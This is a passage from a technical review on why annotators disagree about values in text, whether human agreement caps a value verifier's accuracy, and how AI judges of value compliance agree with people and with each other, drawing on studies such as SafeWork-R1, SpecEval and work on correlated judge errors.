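Stable differences between readers might come partly from their own values. To look for such a link, Epstein and colleagues predicted each person's ratings of posts from their own values, age, politics and other characteristics. Holding a value predicted seeing it in a post for eight of the 19 values: achievement, dominance, resources, stimulation, self-directed thought, self-directed action, personal security and societal security.

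Epstein and colleagues suggest that people project their values onto what they read. Alternatively, someone who cares about achievement may have had more practice at noticing it. A habit of choosing high numbers on every scale could also contribute, although including people's other values in the analysis should partly account for that.

The list leaves out caring, humility and dependability, the three values on which raters were furthest from the consensus. So people's own values help explain some disagreements, but apparently not the largest ones.

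Republicans were also more likely to see hedonism, stimulation, self-directed thought, self-directed action, humility and nature in a post. The researchers assigned posts at random, so this is unlikely to be because Republicans read different material. Age made a detectable difference only for interpersonal conformity, the value of not upsetting other people. Adjusting the model to individuals improved its predictions more for Republicans and for men, so the consensus model may have suited these groups less well.

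Someone's party is still a poor guide to how that person reads a text. *Who and What?* (2026) analyses annotators' characteristics and the language of the texts, and concludes that much of the variation may come from how particular individuals respond to particular items. The Twitter corpus can't show how far this holds for moral foundations, because Ren and colleagues had no access to the annotators' politics or moral questionnaires.

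### Five sources of disagreement

The error account and perspectivism each describe some of what happens when people label values. Asking what caused a particular disagreement is more useful than choosing between the two accounts. The last two columns of the table below list what we would expect to see from each cause, though most of these expectations still need testing on value labels.

| Source | Example | If the annotator labels the text again | If the annotator reviews the label |
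|---|---|---|---|
| Carelessness | Someone tired clicks the wrong box | The label often changes | They correct it |
| Unclear instructions | A guide lists rebelling under both betrayal and subversion | They probably follow the same private rule | They change it once the guide is clearer |
| Ambiguous text | A message calls the situation with abortion "reprehensible" without saying why | The label may change | They accept more than one label |
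| Differing concepts of a value | One person counts all kindness as benevolence, another only kindness to people close to them | The label stays the same | They defend it |
| Differing background | One reader recognises a line of scripture and sees tradition, another does not | The label stays the same | They may change it after learning the source |

The causes of disagreement often combine. A reader's politics can affect the label more when the text is ambiguous, and a tired annotator is more likely to rely on a habitual idea of a value.

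Whether an annotator's different concept of a value counts as an error also depends on the instructions. Under a broad definition of benevolence, an annotator can defensibly apply the label to general kindness. Once Rakshit and colleagues restricted benevolence to the welfare of a specific close person, the same label became a mistake. Developers who write a narrow definition are therefore choosing one of several defensible readings, and they need a reason for that choice beyond the higher agreement it produces.

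## Does human agreement set a ceiling on how accurate a value verifier can be?

Many researchers have assumed that a model cannot agree with people more often than people agree with each other. If that were true, low agreement about values would strictly limit how accurate a value verifier could be, and a verifier that agreed with annotators as often as they agree with each other could not be improved.

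Human agreement sets a ceiling on a value verifier's accuracy only in one special case. Disagreement still limits how well a verifier can score, but the limit depends on why people disagree and what developers compare the verifier with.

### The claim and the counterexamples

The main hypothesis of *Multilingual Twitter Sentiment Classification* (Mozetič, Grčar and Smailović, 2016) is that agreement between annotators approximates an upper bound on a classifier's performance. In three of the paper's data sets, the classifier scored close to the annotators' agreement, and in three others a gap remained. This fits the hypothesis, but we would see the same pattern if the classifiers were not very good yet. *Counting on Consensus* (2026), a survey of agreement measures, describes the claim as a long-held assumption that AI evaluators now challenge.

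Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, quote six papers that claim human agreement sets an upper limit on machine performance, and none of the six cites any evidence for it. A professional search service couldn't find a source either. Two of the quotations are more cautious, describing a limit on "our ability to measure" performance rather than on performance itself.

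Boguslav and Cohen then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, described in six papers, that scored higher than the annotators' agreement. The median agreement was 0.75 and the median system score was 0.836. Because they were searching for counterexamples, the result doesn't show how common such systems are.

The comparison also mixes measures, because most of the papers report F1 for the system, while agreement is often reported as kappa. Boguslav and Cohen point out that the two are equivalent when chance agreement is close to zero, as when annotators mark phrases in a long document. For yes/no labels, they can differ widely. In the balanced version of the humility example, kappa was 0.80, but the two annotators' F1 against each other was 0.90. If a system's F1 were compared with that kappa, a system no better than either annotator would seem to beat them by 10 points.

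A verifier can agree with human annotators more often than they agree with each other. Suppose two annotators give the same yes/no label to 78 of 100 texts. A verifier that gives the agreed label on those 78 will match exactly one annotator on each of the other 22, whichever label it picks, so it agrees with each annotator on an average of 89 texts.

Something similar happened with the 1,000 Russian texts, on which two annotators agreed 62.4% of the time. The published percentages imply that the language models' choice of value matched an annotator's 78% of the time on average, and no set of labels could have averaged more than 81.2%. The 78% overstates the models' accuracy because they had helped to select the texts.

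### Can a model learn this from conflicting labels?

In *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022) used simulated annotators to test whether agreement between annotators limits a model's performance, and scored the annotators and the model with the same measure. Each item in their first simulation has a single number x, drawn from a bell curve centred on zero. Each of two annotators says "yes" with probability 1/(1 + e⁻ˣ), so they nearly always say "yes" when x is very high and are equally likely to say "yes" or "no" when x is zero. The annotators label 500 training items each, and both label the same 100 test items. A simple statistical model learns from the 1,000 training labels and predicts the test labels.

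Over 100 runs, the model's average F1 against the annotators was 0.67, while the annotators' F1 against each other was 0.58. The corresponding kappas were about 0.35 and 0.16. The model scored higher because it always gives the likelier answer, whereas the annotators sometimes give the other one. If each annotator says "yes" to an item 70% of the time, two annotators agree on it 58% of the time (0.7² + 0.3²), but a model that always says "yes" agrees with each annotator 70% of the time.

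The two simulated annotators follow the same rule, so they could equally be one person labelling everything twice. A person's agreement with themselves therefore doesn't set a ceiling on a verifier's accuracy either.

Richie and colleagues then made the simulation more realistic. They gave the annotators different thresholds for saying "yes", varied how consistent they were, and hid from the model a second variable that the annotators used. In half of the 54 combinations of these settings, the model's answers were random in the same way as the annotators', and in the other half it always gave its likelier answer. The model beat the annotators' agreement in 46 combinations, including 26 of the 27 in which it always gave its likelier answer. In the one exception among those 27, the annotators were very consistent and had identical thresholds, and the variable hidden from the model was fairly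 important.

Giving the simulated annotators different thresholds for saying "yes" widened the model's lead, because it learned a compromise that was closer to each annotator than they were to each other. But these annotators differ only in their thresholds. Two real readers looking for humility may respond to entirely different features of a text, and a verifier could then match both fairly often without reflecting either reader's idea of humility.

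Low agreement is still a warning sign that a model may perform poorly. Agreement and model performance correlated at 0.48 across the runs of the first simulation, and had a rank correlation of 0.81 across the 20 systems that Boguslav and Cohen found. Richie and colleagues suspect the idea of a ceiling has survived partly because of this correlation and partly because most older models were too weak to beat their annotators. *SemClinBr*, which describes a corpus of clinical notes in Portuguese, quotes a more defensible view from Roberts and colleagues that agreement shows how hard a task is but does not set an upper bound on performance.

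### The ceiling when disagreement is random error

Suppose every text has one correct yes/no label and each annotator gives it with probability a. If their errors are independent, two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong:

A = a² + (1 − a)²

Solving for a gives

a = (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2

If A is 0.78, the quantity under the square root (PABAK) is 0.56 and a is 0.874. A perfect verifier would match one annotator whenever that annotator is right, which is 87.4% of the time. This is slightly below the 89% in the earlier example because both annotators make the same mistake on 1.6% of texts, where a perfect verifier matches neither.

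The majority label of three annotators is correct if at least two of them are right:

a³ + 3a²(1 − a) = 0.956

A perfect verifier therefore matches a three-person majority 95.6% of the time and a five-person majority 98.4% of the time. The ceiling rises towards 100% as more people label each text, because independent errors increasingly cancel out.

If a verifier's errors are independent of the annotators' errors, it only has to be more than 87.4% accurate to score above 78% against a single annotator's labels.

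### The special case in which the claim is true

Annotators tend to make more errors on difficult texts. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman model the extreme case, in which annotators label every easy text correctly and flip a coin on each hard one. With 800 easy texts and 200 hard ones, two annotators agree on about 900. A verifier that gets every easy text right also matches one annotator on about 900, because it matches on all the easy texts and about half of the hard ones, so human agreement is exactly the ceiling in this model.

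To see how special this is, suppose a share p of readers would say "yes" to a text, where p is at least one half. Two randomly chosen readers agree with probability p² + (1 − p)², and the best single verdict, "yes", matches one reader with probability p. Since 1 − p is no larger than p,

p² + (1 − p)² ≤ p² + p(1 − p) = p

The two sides are equal only if p is 1 or one half. So the best possible verifier's accuracy is higher than the human agreement rate unless, on every text, readers either all agree or split evenly.

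About 100 of the 900 agreed labels in the example are probably coin flips, but Beigman Klebanov and Beigman find that researchers who want 95% confidence should allow for up to 125, or 13.8%. To be equally confident that at most 5% of the agreed labels are coin flips, researchers could accept only 33 disagreements in 1,000 texts, which corresponds to a kappa of 0.93.

More annotators help a lot. If five annotators are unanimous on 660 of 1,000 texts, the most likely kappa is only about 0.64, but the 660 unanimous labels meet the 5% standard. Researchers who discard a whole data set because of a low kappa may therefore lose a clean subset. However, developers can't use that subset to learn how a verifier handles disputed texts.

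Random labels in the test set also make it harder to compare verifiers. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman calculate that two equally good classifiers could differ by chance by up to 35 "correct" answers on the 900 texts annotators agreed on.

Foley (2018), in *Explainable Agreement through Simulation for Tasks with Subjective Labels*, supports the weaker claim about "our ability to measure" performance. Foley argues that once a classifier does better than a realistic simulated human, a data set can't show that the classifier is really better, because it may have learned noise in the data. Foley used 343 web pages that people had labelled for controversy. The score was AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen controversial page ranks above a randomly chosen uncontroversial one. The most favourable simulation of a human had a median AUC of 0.89, and the best published classifier had 0.856. Foley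 concluded that nobody should believe further improvements without more labels.

Caution is sensible with so few pages, but the simulated human isn't an upper limit. It picks one of a page's actual labels at random, so a classifier that predicted the typical label could do better without learning any noise. Testing on separate labels also helps prevent learned noise from raising the classifier's score, provided the errors in those labels have no pattern the classifier could have learned from its training labels.

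### The ceiling when readers differ in stable ways

When readers disagree because they have settled but different ideas of a value, a verifier can't average the disagreement away as it could with errors. Suppose five readers judge whether each of three texts expresses a value, and they split 5–0, 4–1 and 3–2. A verifier does best by giving the majority's verdict on each text, which matches 100%, 80% and 60% of the readers, or 80% on average. Two randomly chosen readers agree only 67% of the time. The verifier can therefore again match readers more often than they match each other, but no single set of verdicts can match more than 80% of their labels.

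Statisticians call the lowest achievable error rate the Bayes error. *Is the Performance of My Deep Network Too Good to Be True?* (2022) estimates it for yes/no labels by averaging the minority's share of labels over all texts, which gives (0 + 0.2 + 0.4)/3 = 20% here. More training data can help a verifier predict the majority's label, but it cannot change how many readers disagree with it.

A verifier that is given each reader's identity can exceed 80% accuracy. If the five readers are consistent and the verifier has learned how each one labels texts, it could in principle match all of them on every text. The annotator layer that improved predictions for moral foundations shows that part of this gain is achievable. However, such a verifier gives different answers for different readers, so developers who want one score per output still have to decide whose answer to use.

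Estimating this ceiling properly takes many readers per text. *Practical estimation of the optimal classification error with soft labels and calibration* (2025) warns that the method relies on the exact share of readers who would choose each label, which "only an oracle would know", and that subjective or biased labels can distort the result.

A ceiling estimated from only a few readers tends to be too high. If the public is evenly split on a text, the best verdict matches 50% of people. But three readers, who cannot split evenly, will all agree a quarter of the time and split two to one otherwise, so the majority verdict will match 75% of them on average. Data sets on values often have only two or three readers per text, so a ceiling calculated directly from those labels will probably be too high.

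### Graded scores

Some value labels are scores, such as the ratings from 0 to 6 for posts on X. Classical test theory, the standard statistical account of noisy ratings, writes rater j's score for text i as

Xᵢⱼ = Tᵢ + εᵢⱼ

Here Tᵢ is the average score text i would receive from the whole population of raters, and εᵢⱼ is rater j's deviation from that average. The reliability of a set of scores is the share of their variance that comes from T. For single ratings, it equals the correlation between two raters.

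Suppose T has a variance of 1 and the deviations have a variance of 4. The correlation between two raters is then 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2. Averaging six raters divides the variance of the deviations by six, to 0.67, so the reliability of the average is 1/1.67 = 0.6. With 16 raters, it is 1/1.25 = 0.8. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of an average of k raters directly from the correlation r between two of them:

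Rₖ = kr / [1 + (k − 1)r]

The remaining noise in the average lowers its correlation with any prediction, an effect called attenuation. Even a verifier that predicted T perfectly would have a correlation of only √Rₖ with the average of k raters, so when reliability is 0.6, the ceiling is 0.77, not 0.6. *SCRIBE* (2026), a paper on modelling meaning, explains that the reliability itself is the correlation to expect between the averages of two separate groups of k raters.

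| Raters averaged | Reliability | Correlation with one further rater | Correlation with a perfect verifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 6 | 0.60 | 0.35 | 0.77 |
| 16 | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.89 |

In *Has Automated Essay Scoring Reached Sufficient Accuracy?*, Uto (2026) derives formulas for the last two columns, using √(rRₖ) for the further rater, and applies them to two collections of student essays, each with two human scores. The measure is quadratic weighted kappa, which penalises a disagreement by the square of its size and behaves much like a correlation here.

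| Essay collection | Two people | One person's likely match with the average | Strongest model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASAP | 0.754 | 0.805 | 0.817 | 0.926 |
| ELLIPSE | 0.501 | 0.577 | 0.685 | 0.816 |

The strongest models exceeded human agreement in both collections but remained well below the ceiling. Their developers tested them in slightly different ways, so small differences between models mean little. Human agreement is a particularly poor estimate of the ceiling when raters are noisy. In the noisiest of Uto's simulations, agreement between two simulated raters was 0.48, while a model that knew the true scores reached 0.80 against the raters' average.

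*Interpretable, Fairly Evaluated Automated L2 Speaking Assessment that Beats the Single-Human Ceiling* (Uehara, 2026) is a good test of the formulas because about 80 trained raters scored each of 140 speeches in English. For fluency, the average correlation between two raters was 0.39. One rater's correlation with the consensus was 0.62, close to the 0.60 that the formula predicts. The consensus had a reliability of 0.979, which puts the ceiling at 0.99. An automated scorer not fitted to the human ratings had a correlation of 0.82 with the consensus, higher than 81% of the raters.

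Comparing a model's score with the ceiling can also show that noisy labels are not the main problem. In *Caption-Mediated Perceived-Safety Estimation for Pedestrian Routing* (2026), single ratings of how safe a street looked had a reliability of just 0.138. The averaged ratings had a reliability of 0.525 and a ceiling of 0.74, but the model reached only 0.26.

### How far to trust these formulas

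The formulas assume that raters' deviations average out to zero and are unrelated to each other and to T. The simplest versions also assume that the deviations are equally large for every text, which is doubtful for values because some posts are much more ambiguous than others. *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) derives a ceiling that allows the size of the deviations to vary between items.

Estimates of reliability can also be shaky, and they can depend on how ratings are grouped. *Right Order, Wrong Scale* (2026), an audit of AI judges against workers' ratings, estimates a reliability of 0.093 for ratings averaged by occupation. This gives a ceiling of about 0.30, which is not universal, according to the paper. Averaging the same ratings over broader families raises reliability to 0.731 and the ceiling to about 0.85. Likewise, a verifier that can't do well on individual posts might still help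 compare the average humility of posts on two forums.

The average rank correlations that Epstein and colleagues report fit the assumptions of the classical formula only loosely. They found a correlation of 0.201 between two people. From that, the formula predicts a correlation of about 0.33 between one person and the average of five others, but they observed 0.260.

One likely reason is that the formula concerns one value across many texts, whereas Epstein and colleagues compared 19 values within each post. They also rounded the consensus scores, and their branching questions make a rater's deviations within a post depend on each other.

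The formula also puts the ceiling for matching one person at √0.201, or 0.45, but developers shouldn't treat that as a realistic target, because the formula overestimates how well people match the consensus. A ceiling that high would leave plenty of room to improve on the fine-tuned GPT-4o, which already agreed with people more than they agreed with each other.

### Four things a verifier could be asked to match

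Suppose 60% of the population sees humility in a text and 40% does not.

| What the verifier has to match | Best possible result |
|---|---|
| One randomly chosen reader | 60% chance of a match |
| The majority vote of five randomly chosen readers | 68% chance of a match |
| The population's distribution of answers | Exact, if the verifier reports 60% |
| The correct answer under a written definition | Certain, if the definition settles the case |

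Mixing up the first two rows can make a verifier look better than people when it isn't. In the random-error example, two annotators agree 78% of the time, but a fourth annotator would match the three-person majority 84% of the time. A verifier that matches that majority 82% of the time is therefore slightly less accurate than a person, even though its score is above 78%. *How Humans and LLMs Read Gender into "Gender-Neutral" Physical Descriptions* (2026) avoids this problem by estimating separate ceilings for a single rater, compared with the average of the others, and for an ideal model, compared with the averaged ratings.

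Disagreement does not limit how accurately a verifier can predict the distribution of answers, but it makes the prediction hard to check. If 60% of all readers would say that a text expresses a value, the share in a sample of six readers will typically be off by about 20 percentage points. To check the predictions, developers would need many more readers per text or a large number of texts.

Whether there is a correct answer depends on the task. One of the systems Boguslav and Cohen found detects lies in court testimony, a task people do only slightly better than chance. Whether a witness lied is a fact, so people's poor agreement doesn't limit how accurate a system can be. But whether a post expresses humility depends on its readers, unless developers adopt a definition precise enough to settle the question. Even then, they need a way to tell which labels follow that definition.

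### Estimating accuracy without the right answers

Xu, Walder and Xu (2021), in *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers*, show that agreement can put bounds on accuracy even if nobody knows the correct labels. Two annotators always agree when both are right. If one annotator's being right makes the other at least as likely to be right as usual, two annotators of accuracy a are both right at least a² of the time. Agreement is therefore at least a², and so

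a ≤ √A

If agreement is 0.78, the average annotator can be at most 88.3% accurate. This limit is only slightly above the 87.4% from the earlier calculation, even though it doesn't assume independent errors or a label with only two options.

Xu and colleagues also use the model's agreement with the aggregated label as a lower bound on its accuracy. This bound holds if, whenever the aggregated label is wrong, the model is more likely to be right than to give the same wrong label. If the lower bound exceeds the upper bound on the annotators' accuracy, the model is more accurate than the average annotator.

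They applied this test to the Stanford Natural Language Inference corpus, in which five people had judged how pairs of sentences relate. The average annotator could be at most 87.9% accurate, and the best model agreed with the aggregated labels 91.9% of the time. On a five-way sentiment task, the upper bound for the average annotator was 66.0% and the best model reached 59.1%, so the test could not show that the model was better than the annotators.

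The assumption behind the lower bound is risky for value verifiers. Xu and colleagues checked it on 200 computer-generated images, for which ten annotators named the most common colour or shape. The assumption held, but the models seem to have been trained on generated images rather than on the annotators' answers. A value verifier is usually trained on annotators' answers, so it is likely to repeat any mistake they share.

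### When annotators share a bias

Suppose developers define humility narrowly, but annotators also tend to see it in any apology. Each rating is the sum of three uncorrelated parts: the strength of humility as defined (variance 1), the annotators' shared response to apologies (variance 1), and the annotator's individual deviation (variance 2). Two annotators' ratings then have a correlation of 0.5. The average of 16 annotators' ratings has an apparent reliability of 0.94, which suggests a ceiling of 0.97.

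A verifier that follows the definition perfectly correlates at only 0.69 with the annotators' average. A verifier that also rewards apologies, exactly as the annotators do, reaches 0.97. Developers who choose the verifier that agrees best with people would pick the biased one. Hiring more annotators with the same habit widens the gap slightly, as the two correlations move towards 0.71 and 1.

Uto similarly warns that shared biases can make the true ceiling lower than the estimated one. Beigman Klebanov and Beigman also note that in Reidsma and Carletta's simulations, the classifier learned to overuse a label when annotators overused it, so its measured accuracy was often higher than its real accuracy. When the annotators' errors were random, measured accuracy was often lower than real accuracy.

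High reliability can't rule out this problem. *Agreement With Humans Is Not a Property of the Judge* (Narayanan, 2026) shows this with ratings of 1,600 news summaries. Three experts and five crowdworkers rated every summary for qualities such as coherence and relevance. For coherence, the experts' average had a reliability of 0.79 and the crowdworkers' average 0.83, so both groups look trustworthy, but the correlation between the two averages was only 0.04.

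Averaged over four qualities, an AI judge's ratings had a correlation of 0.55 with the experts' ratings and 0.04 with the crowdworkers'. Using a model 64 times as large as the smallest one tested greatly improved agreement with the experts but not with the crowdworkers. The crowdworkers' ratings depended partly on which article was being summarized but hardly at all on which system wrote the summary.

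Narayanan doesn't claim that the experts were right, and they had seen each other's scores before their final round, which could have made their ratings more similar. But a developer with only the crowdworkers' ratings would have calculated a ceiling of 0.91 for coherence and concluded that the judge was very poor, while one with only the experts' ratings would have found it fairly good.

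## How well do AI judges of value compliance match people and each other?

Developers measure a value verifier's accuracy against a set of labels, so the score means little unless readers know who made the labels and how much other people would agree with them.

### A verifier trained on 80,000 labels

Shanghai AI Lab's *SafeWork-R1* (2025) describes a language model trained by reinforcement learning and the verifiers that supplied its rewards for safety and values. The value verifier takes a question, sometimes with an image, and a response to it. It either writes out its reasoning and then gives a verdict of "good" or "bad", or directly gives the probability that the response is good.

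To make the training data, the lab worked with experts from the humanities and social sciences on a list of over 70 kinds of value-related situation. GPT-4o wrote scenarios in which values conflict, and the lab turned these into questions with several answers each. AI models and human reviewers then narrowed about 140,000 candidates to just over 80,000. An answer counts as "good" only if it fits the desired values and, when the question is malicious, steers the conversation towards something constructive. Under this rule, a bare refusal to help with blackmail would be "bad", a label many people would dispute.

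The lab's account of the value verifier gives no figure for how often the reviewers agreed. It also doesn't make clear whether people assigned the labels or only checked them.

The verifier started as Qwen2.5-VL-72B, an open model from Alibaba. The lab trained it with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several attempts at the same prompt. The lab presumably rewarded verdicts that matched the label. It then tested the trained verifier on six public benchmarks and four parts of its own test set.

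| Model | Public tests | Lab's own tests | Average of all ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B before this training | 76.8% | 68.7% | 73.6% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 72.4% | 84.1% | 77.1% |
| Value verifier | 84.6% | 93.5% | 88.2% |

Training added 25 points on the lab's own tests but only 8 on the public ones. Some of that difference is expected, because the verifier had learned the lab's definition of "good" and the other models had not. The lab also removed examples that certain "target models" answered correctly. If it filtered the test set the same way, some of the other models would score badly by design. GPT-4o was right on only 37% of the English questions with images, where guessing would get about half.

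The verifier reproduces the lab's labels well, matching 93.5% of them. How well it would match other people's labels depends on how often people agree with each other, and that figure is missing. Suppose a second team of reviewers would agree with the lab on 80% of the test examples. The verifier would then match the second team on between 73.5% and 86.5% of them, depending on how much its disagreements with the lab overlapped with theirs. If the second team would agree with the lab on 99%, the verifier would match them on at least 92.5%.

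### Three judges apply one specification

A written specification might make judges more consistent. OpenAI's Model Spec is a long public document on how its models should behave, and AI judges supply much of the training signal when developers train models on such documents. In *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences Among Language Models*, Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) gave the whole document to Claude 4 Sonnet, o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The three judges assessed 5,000 responses from OpenAI models to requests that force a choice between two values. Each judge reasoned about possible violations, then marked each response as compliant, non-compliant or ambiguous.

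Claude flagged 48.1% of the responses as non-compliant or ambiguous, Gemini 36.5% and o3 35.5%. Pairs of judges agreed on 68% to 77% of the responses, which implies that all three agreed on only about 58%. Fleiss' kappa was 0.42, and rare labels can't explain this low value because the judges flagged about 40% of the responses overall.

Claude was the strictest judge overall, but strictness explains only part of its disagreement with o3. Claude flagged 12.6 percentage points more responses than o3 did, which would account for disagreement on 12.6% of responses. The two disagreed on 32.5%, so about 23% of all responses must have been flagged only by Claude and about 10% only by o3.

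In one disputed case, a parent who wanted to homeschool without teaching evolution or climate change asked for a science curriculum that would still prepare the children for college. The response gave a detailed outline that left out both topics. o3 judged it compliant because the request was permissible, the outline contained no falsehoods, and the response gently mentioned the value of a well-rounded education. Claude judged it non-compliant because the specification stresses factual accuracy and well-supported science, and the outline deliberately omitted two established theories.

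Both judges identified the omission but disagreed about whether leaving out true information breaks a rule about accuracy. A sentence in the specification could settle that. Without one, a policy trained with o3 as its verifier would learn to write the curriculum as asked, and a policy trained with Claude would learn to add the missing topics or decline.

In a dispute about a bank's lending criteria, the judges' positions were reversed, with Claude passing an educational example of a lending model and o3 objecting that it lacked a disclaimer about financial advice. Zhang and colleagues checked the disagreements and attributed most to differing interpretations rather than oversights. No outside annotators labelled the responses, so the study can't show which judge agreed most with ordinary readers. The judges would probably agree more often on everyday requests than on these, which were written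 to create a conflict.

The failure rate depended heavily on the rule for combining the judges' verdicts. Among the requests to which OpenAI's models gave the most divergent responses, all five models failed on 9.7% when a majority of judges had to object, and on 49.4% when one objection was enough to count as a failure.

### Judges and people on the same responses

Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026), in *VIAS*, tested ways to make language models follow an organisation's values. Their scenarios were workplace dilemmas, each tagged with the relevant values from a list of 21, such as confidentiality and innovation. For each tagged value, an AI judge decided whether the response complied with it, violated it or left it unclear. A second judge from another developer then rescored the same responses. The two judges gave the same label to 87.6% of 41,376 scenario-value pairs (kappa = 0.544).

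Small disagreements add up despite the 87.6% agreement rate, because the main measure of success requires a response to comply with every tagged value, and each scenario had about four. With no steering, the first judge passed 61% to 64% of each model's responses, while the second passed only 44% to 47%.

The judges were more consistent about which method worked better. In all nine main comparisons, their scores favoured the same method and led to the same conclusion about statistical significance, although the results of a few other comparisons depended on the judge.

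Two people with experience of working in medium-sized and large organisations also labelled 60 of the responses, giving 248 labels each.

| Pair | Raw agreement | Kappa |
|---|---|---|
| The two people | 76.6% | 0.25 |
| First person and first judge | 80.6% | 0.40 |
| Second person and first judge | 81.5% | 0.43 |
| Each person and second judge | not given | 0.27 and 0.30 |
| The two judges | not given | 0.71 |

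The first judge agreed with each person more often than the two people agreed with each other, but only because it matched one of them whenever they differed. The two people gave the same label in 190 cases, and the judge matched 172 of those labels. In the other 58 cases, it matched the first person 28 times and the second 30 times.

The 18 cases in which the judge contradicted both people are more informative about its quality. Mittal and colleagues found that when the judge disagreed with people, it was usually stricter, answering "unclear" where people saw compliance. The sample is small, and the researchers chose the scenarios partly because the judge's verdicts on them differed between methods.

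*SpecEval* (Ahmed, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) audited 16 models against rules published by OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. To check their three AI judges, the researchers had three paid annotators decide whether 60 responses complied with statements from OpenAI's Model Spec. Kappa between pairs of annotators was 0.23, 0.01 and −0.02. Between individual annotators and individual AI judges, it ranged from −0.09 to 0.34.

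Ahmed and colleagues emphasise that each annotator agreed with the judges, on average, at least as well as with the other annotators. This is weak evidence for the judges because the third annotator agreed with everyone else at only about chance level. Without that person, the two remaining annotators have a kappa of 0.23 with each other and an average of 0.21 with the judges, so the judges' advantage disappears. The researchers attribute the low kappas to the large share of compliant responses, which is plausible, but they don't report the raw agreement needed to tell how much this explains.

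Neither study shows that people can apply these rules consistently, so if a developer reports that a judge "matches human agreement" in this setting, that level of agreement may be very low.

### The same verdict on different grounds

Judges can agree closely on verdicts but have different reasons for them. In *Agreement Is Not Alignment*, Machidon, Centa Strahovnik and colleagues (2026) selected 500 short moral questions from an existing benchmark. Three people answered each question, and for some kinds of question they also chose the reasons for their answer from a list. Language models did the same.

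Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and ChatGPT 5.2 each matched the majority verdict on 88% to 89% of the questions. People agreed with each other on 88%, but it is fairer to compare the models with a fourth person, who would match the majority about 93% of the time if people's disagreements were random errors.

Some questions concern excuses for not doing one's duty. In one, somebody who is supposed to pay cash at a toll booth says, "No because I stole this car." All three people and all the models rejected the excuse. Two of the people called it irrelevant, since stealing a car doesn't affect whether the driver owes the toll, while every model called it morally wrong. Across all the excuses, people's most common choice was "irrelevant" (38%), while these three models chose "morally wrong" 57% of the time.

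The difference could matter when a verifier judges a new case. Suppose someone asks a father whether he should be collecting his children from school, and he answers that he can't because he is in prison for theft. A reader who considers relevance would accept the excuse, but a verifier that reacts to wrongdoing might reject it. Developers who had checked only verdicts on cases like the toll booth would not expect that rejection.

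A model's stated grounds may not be what produced its verdict, as Machidon and colleagues acknowledge. People also chose different grounds from each other. When they named the moral principles, such as keeping promises or avoiding harm, behind their judgements of excuses, the average overlap between two people was only 0.27 on a scale from 0 to 1. The overlap between people and models was 0.24, so this measure alone is poor evidence that models differ from people more than people differ from each other. The consistent shift from "irrelevant" to "morally wrong" is better evidence, although the five annotators shared a broadly Central European background.

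### When a model's labels can be told from a person's

Nakamura and colleagues argue that people and recent language models are "observationally equivalent" when they code texts. The three researchers and 13 models applied the same instructions to 100 texts from each of 14 political science studies. For each study, they answered a yes/no question about the texts, such as whether a text uses moral rhetoric.

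In the seven studies where people agreed most, their average alpha was 0.61, and all but one of the models had an alpha of 0.47 to 0.64 with them. In the other seven, alpha was 0.28 between people and 0.29 to 0.44 between those models and people. Models also matched people less often on texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, the models matched the third researcher about 89% of the time when the other two agreed on a text, compared with 66% when they disagreed.

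The exception was Mistral 7B, the oldest model, whose labels agreed noticeably less with people's. For one study, the researchers wrote longer instructions with clearer definitions and rules for mixed cases, which raised agreement between people from 0.27 to 0.64. Agreement also rose for several newer models, to between 0.54 and 0.64, but fell for Mistral 7B and another small model. The project's 165 crowdworkers agreed with the researchers less than the newer models did.

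A model could agree with each person as often as people agree with each other and still lean in one direction when it differs from them, so equal rates of agreement don't make the labels interchangeable. The models that labelled moral foundations leaned in this way, marking care much more readily than people did. Nakamura and colleagues also tested classification of political texts, not compliance with values. Their results support using disagreement between models to find texts that are likely to divide people, but give less reason to assume that people will agree about a text because the models do.

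### Why several judges can be wrong together

Developers often ask several AI judges and keep the verdicts on which they agree. This works well if the judges make mistakes independently. Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested that assumption by having judges pick the better of two responses and comparing their picks with reference labels. They calculated the correlation ρ between the judges' errors, then the effective number of judges among n:

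n / [1 + (n − 1)ρ]

The errors of the ten judges in the researchers' main panel had an average correlation of 0.206, so the panel provided about as much information as 3.5 judges with independent errors. Stronger models had more highly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. The table compares five small open models with a panel of GPT-5.6-sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5.

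| Judges | Test | Average accuracy | Error correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five open models | General | 66% | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | General | 92% | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3% |
| Five open models | Safety | 65% | 0.29 | 2.3 | 69.0% |
| GPT, Claude and Grok | Safety | 71% | 0.60 | 1.4 | 68.0% |

Take two judges that are each right 92% of the time. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong on 0.08 × 0.08 = 0.64% of pairs, and a verdict on which they agreed would be wrong less than 1% of the time. With a correlation of 0.56, both are wrong on

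0.08² + 0.56 × 0.08 × 0.92 = 4.8%

of pairs, and about 5% of their shared verdicts are wrong. A second opinion therefore cuts the error rate from 8% to 5%, when a developer who assumed independence would expect 0.75%. On the safety pairs, the majority vote of the three strong models was no more accurate than the average single judge.

An "error" in this study is any judgment that differs from the reference label. If some reference labels are disputable, which is likely for the safety pairs, judges that made the same "error" may sometimes have shared a defensible reading. Hossain and colleagues randomly flipped up to 10% of the labels for their main panel and found little change in the correlation, but random flips don't reproduce the effect of a bias among the people who made the labels.

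Questions with factual answers avoid this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) examined 71 models on multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% for random choices. Models from the same company made more similar errors, as did more accurate models, regardless of company.

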